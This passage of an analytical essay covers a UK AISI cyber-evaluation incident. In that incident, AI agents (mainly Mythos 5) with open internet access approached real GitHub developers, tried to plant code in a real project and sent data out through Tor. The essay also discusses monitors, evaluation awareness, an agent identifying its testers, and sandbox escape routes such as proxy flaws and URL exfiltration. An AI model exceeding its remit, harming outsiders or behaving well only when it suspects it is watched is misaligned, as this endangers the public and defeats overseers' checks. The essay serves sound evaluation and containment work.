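| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The last row is less reassuring than it looks, because it averages only about nine runs per model. If a model misbehaved in a quarter of its runs, the chance of nine clean runs in a row would be

0.75⁹ = 0.075, or about 8%

The runs also affected one another. One agent left public messages and account details on GitHub, the website where programmers share code, and agents in later runs found and used them. Resetting a virtual machine does not delete messages on a public website. The open connection therefore both endangered outsiders and spoiled the experiment, since some agents started with help that others didn't have. A single Mythos 5 agent took most of the 19 actions in one sustained effort, so they were not 19 independent decisions to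 misbehave.

### An alarm that nobody had built for the test

On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found its attempt to plant code in a real project. Within an hour of the alert, they had stopped every run and isolated the machines.

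The response to the alarm was fast, but the unsanctioned behaviour had begun on 25 July, up to three days earlier. The alarm was part of the institute's general security and reacted to an unusual kind of traffic, not to an agent leaving its task. An agent that did the same things over an ordinary connection might not have set it off.

People outside the institute did much to prevent harm. The project's maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment. UK AISI concedes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on someone being vigilant.

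The virtual machines were not breached, and no agent tried to break out of them or attack the institute's own systems. In terms of the three axes of isolation in the institute's sandboxing protocol, the host was therefore well protected but the network was wide open.

### Why the agents went outside the task

The agents were trying to complete their task. UK AISI's technical report lists five possible contributing factors to the incident, according to Out-Law, a legal news service. Three of them are faults in how the institute ran the test.

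The first fault was that nobody had told the agents what they must not do on the internet. The institute had not thought such instructions clearly necessary for models with alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend. The instructions are easy to add to a prompt, so they are worth including, but how much they help probably depends on the model. In Anthropic's reruns of the Irregular incidents, Opus 4.7 responded to added clues much better than Mythos 5 did.

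In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without leaving the intended scope. UK AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards more creative and more transgressive solutions. The mistake cannot be the whole explanation, because in other runs the agent had all the instructions it needed and still left the scope. To measure how much the mistake contributed, the institute could test the same model with both the correct and the faulty prompt on a range connected to a simulated internet.

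The lack of live monitoring is the hardest of the three to excuse. On 21 July, four days before the first unsanctioned action, AISI had published a post saying it found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating on a puzzle is much less serious than deceiving a stranger, but in both cases an agent acts in a way its testers did not intend. The institute says it had judged open access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. All its other evaluations already had fine-grained network controls.

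### What the institute promised and what it has done

The institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and committed to making three changes before restarting them. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, reports that the institute has made all three, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency. The institute resumed most of its evaluation work that week, which implies that some was still on hold. It describes the changes as the first phase of a longer job.

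The institute's first commitment was to control internet access more tightly. Teams must now justify access for each evaluation, whereas it had been the default for these ranges. The change matters because an open connection always has an obvious benefit for the person running the test, while the risks fall mostly on people who have no part in it.

The second was real-time monitoring that can flag or block an action during an evaluation. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, demanded the same of AI developers and users generally, saying in an NCSC statement that relying on detection after the fact would not be enough.

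A live monitor has to be accurate as well as fast. Suppose each of the 122 runs involves 2,000 actions, and the monitor wrongly stops 0.1% of harmless ones (both figures are invented):

122 × 2,000 × 0.001 = 244 false alarms

That is 61 a day over four days, which a small team could check properly. An error rate of 1% would produce 610 a day, and tired staff would soon start approving them unread. Rules about network traffic should produce fewer false alarms than a language model judging whether each action is appropriate. But they would miss misconduct at a permitted address, so a careful tester would want both kinds of monitor.

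Anthropic's statements about the July incident show why a developer's claim that its monitoring would have caught a problem needs checking. The company said its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. The same article reports that Anthropic admitted one of its AI-powered monitors would probably have missed it, because the model's faulty reasoning made the actions look justified. Both statements can be true if Anthropic uses several monitors. But the claim of immediate detection is Anthropic's own, and the test ran on someone else's machines.

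The third commitment was to redesign the evaluations. The institute is adding checks that each task is correctly specified and that an agent can solve it in the intended way, much as Amazon's engineers run a known fix before relying on a programming task. It also says that evaluations should assume a capable model may try to exceed its remit, and should limit in advance how far it could get.

So far the evidence for these reforms is the institute's own account, and the institute has as much of a stake in how its sandbox is judged as any company would. It planned an independent review of the incident by METR, but was still settling the scope when it published its report. It is also searching old records for similar behaviour, and had scanned about 40,000 past transcripts by the time iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. This search should be useful,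 because the July agents were probably not the first to have open access and an incentive to misuse it.

The government has since announced plans for the institute, the NCSC and a government department to develop ways to contain incidents involving agents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Ministers also want to amend a cyber security bill to cover the reporting of serious incidents and near misses. A near-miss rule would suit cases like this one, where the attempts failed and the public learned of them because the institute chose to publish.

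### Better training or better guessing

On 23 October 2026, the institute and Anthropic each published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did.

The institute gave the model a standard summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. In some versions, researchers edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected to the evaluation. The Indian Express reports that these edits did not lower the rate of attacks. When asked, the model agreed that the attack would be harmful but attacked anyway.

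The model often concluded, wrongly, that the targets were simulated. It never justified its choice by mistaking a simulated target for a real one. The institute calls this motivated reasoning. A merely confused model should sometimes err in the other direction. A model trained largely in simulations has some reason to expect another one, but that expectation should weaken when the summary clearly identifies the target as a real person.

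According to the institute's technical report, quoted by Willison, it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. The model's written reasoning is ambiguous. In one passage quoted by iTnews, it judged that GitHub was more likely "genuinely real" but still appears to have treated the developers there as part of the exercise.

Anthropic replayed the incident by restarting models from a point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Newer Anthropic models had also done better than Mythos 5 in the company's September simulation.

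The institute warns that models may act differently if they have information that they are in a simulation or being tested for alignment failures. The low rates of the better-behaved models may therefore overstate how far better training has fixed the fault. If those models were quicker to suspect a test, their rates would be a poor guide to how they behave in real work.

Evaluation awareness could also raise or lower the attack rate. Mythos 5 seems to have treated the idea that nothing was real as permission to attack, but another model might behave well because it thinks the target is fake and the examiners are watching. A low attack rate would therefore be reassuring about behaviour outside the laboratory only if the model spared the target because it took them for a real person.

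Newer models do not behave better in every test. UK AISI reported on 28 September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks through software that other people rely on) more often than OpenAI's earlier models. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gives the rates as 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These attacks were also simulated, so the same doubt applies, but here the tester did not make the model.

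Anthropic's newer models have had less independent testing. Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1 before releasing it in September. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes a letter from the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, saying that no organisation outside the US had access to the model. The article also covers reports that the White House had asked both companies to hold back later models until American officials had tested them. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in October that the institute was again testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but the announcement did not list them all (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). The gap in access resulted from American policy, not from the institute's own security pause.

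### An experiment that could separate them

To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to vary how much the situation looks like a test while keeping everything else the same.

The researchers could start from the July transcript just before the attack, when everything the agent had seen from the outside world was real. They would prepare two versions, one with added signs of a test, such as a leftover note about scoring, and one with as many signs as possible removed. From that point on, the tools would be simulated, and the researchers would record only whether the model's next few actions began an attack, before it had much chance to notice the simulation.

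Before measuring attacks, they should ask separate copies of the model how likely each version is to be a test. If the answers don't differ, the clues have failed and the experiment can't provide evidence about awareness. Otherwise, they could compare attack rates. The numbers below are invented.

| Explanation for a model's good behaviour | Attacks with clear signs of a test | Attacks with few signs of a test |
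|---|---|---|
| Training made it more careful | 5% | 5% |
| It behaves well because it suspects a test | 5% | 60% |

With 100 runs in each cell, the usual margin of error is about 4 points on the 5% figures and 10 points on the 60% figure, so the experiment is large enough to distinguish these patterns easily. A real result might well fall between them, at 5% and 20% for example, which would suggest that both explanations are partly right.

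The researchers would need one more condition, in which the prompt openly authorises the same attack on a simulated project. A model that fails to carry out the authorised attack may have a low attack rate in the other conditions only because it lacks the skill, as with the weaker agents in OpenAgentSafety. This is plausible because the institute found motivated reasoning more often in Mythos 5 than in less capable Anthropic models. The transcript could also cause errors, since the other models would be continuing a history that Mythos 5 wrote and might treat it as unusual. The institute's standard summary reduces that problem.

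Asking a model what it believes is also unreliable when its statements and actions conflict as badly as Mythos 5's did. UK AISI says that the model's written reasoning alone cannot establish what drove it, and that finding out would take further experiments and more information about its training. With white-box access, researchers could look for the internal activity that accompanies recognising a test, suppress it, and see whether attacks increase. Anthropic could do this itself, but an outsider would need its cooperation. To test the training explanation directly, Anthropic could also train two copies of one model, one with the data meant to correct the fault and one without, and run the experiment on both.

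### An agent can find out who is testing it

The version with few signs of a test would be the hard one to build. In April 2026, UK AISI reported putting OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a sandbox on its research platform. The institute had taken steps to hide what the platform was, but the agent still worked out the institute's name, the identity of one of its operators, and when some of the institute's research had taken place.

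Realistic staff names and believable emails do little to make a fictional company convincing if an agent can tell that it is running on a government safety institute's computers. A testing organisation would have to check account names, network addresses, software settings and old files for identifying details, and the same agent could help by looking for any that remain. An agent's failure to identify the institute would still not prove that it believed its work was real.

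The April result also makes me less confident in good scores from any hosted sandbox, including the ones in earlier sections, than in bad ones. An agent may behave well only because it knows who is watching, whereas misbehavior under the same conditions still shows that it can misbehave.

### How much internet a test needs

Containment can make a test less realistic, because an agent may take the lack of a working internet connection as a sign that it is being tested. The sign isn't conclusive, since many companies also block outside access on sensitive machines, but an agent that finds many web pages missing has good reason to suspect a test. Testers can choose among several arrangements.

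| Network | What it preserves | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Open internet | Everything an attacker could use | The agent can reach real people |
| A list of permitted addresses | Live downloads from chosen sites | The gateway has a flaw, or a permitted site also accepts messages |
| Local copies of tools and websites | Most of the tools, and repeatable runs | Gaps in the copies reveal the test |
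| No outside connection | The challenge itself | The agent may notice, and it cannot use anything the testers forgot |

A list of addresses alone might not have prevented the July incident, because GitHub, where the agents approached real developers, is also an obvious place to download tools. The controls would have to distinguish reading from writing, for example by allowing downloads but blocking new accounts and uploads. Even then, an agent could send information out by putting it in the address of a page it requests.

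The gateway can also fail. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's models were in an isolated evaluation that could get software packages through a proxy, a server that passes on approved requests. They found a previously unknown flaw in the proxy and got out through it, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. The commentary rightly separates this from Irregular's misconfiguration. UK AISI's case differs from both because the connection was working as intended. Its agents neither broke a barrier nor found one missing by accident, and checking the connection before each run would have found nothing wrong.

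OpenAI's offline environment for training and testing, from October 2026, belongs in the table's last row. Being offline removes the kind of route that OpenAI's models used in July. Covering training as well as testing is sensible because agents also act through tools during training and, according to UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), risks now emerge during development itself. Outsiders should test how well the environment is isolated, ideally by having a capable agent try to get out.

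Commercial sandbox software needs the same testing. NVIDIA's OpenShell, for instance, lets an operator set rules on which files and network addresses an agent may reach. Such rules are useful for ordinary office agents, but a supplier's description only indicates what the software is meant to block. An independent party has to test what it blocks when an agent as persistent as Mythos 5 tries to get past it.

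For most hacking tests, the loss of realism seems acceptable. A range can include its own code-sharing site and simulated developers, as OpenAgentSafety does with its office, so the agent can try to deceive them without affecting real people. The results will be less accurate about how real developers respond, but the institute never had permission to experiment on them.

The July test gave models open internet access with their safeguards off. Testers can usually avoid this combination by measuring raw ability in a sealed range and testing conduct on the live internet with safeguards on. They need the combination mainly to study an attacker who obtains a model without its safeguards. Such a test should include a monitor that can block a message before it reaches a stranger.
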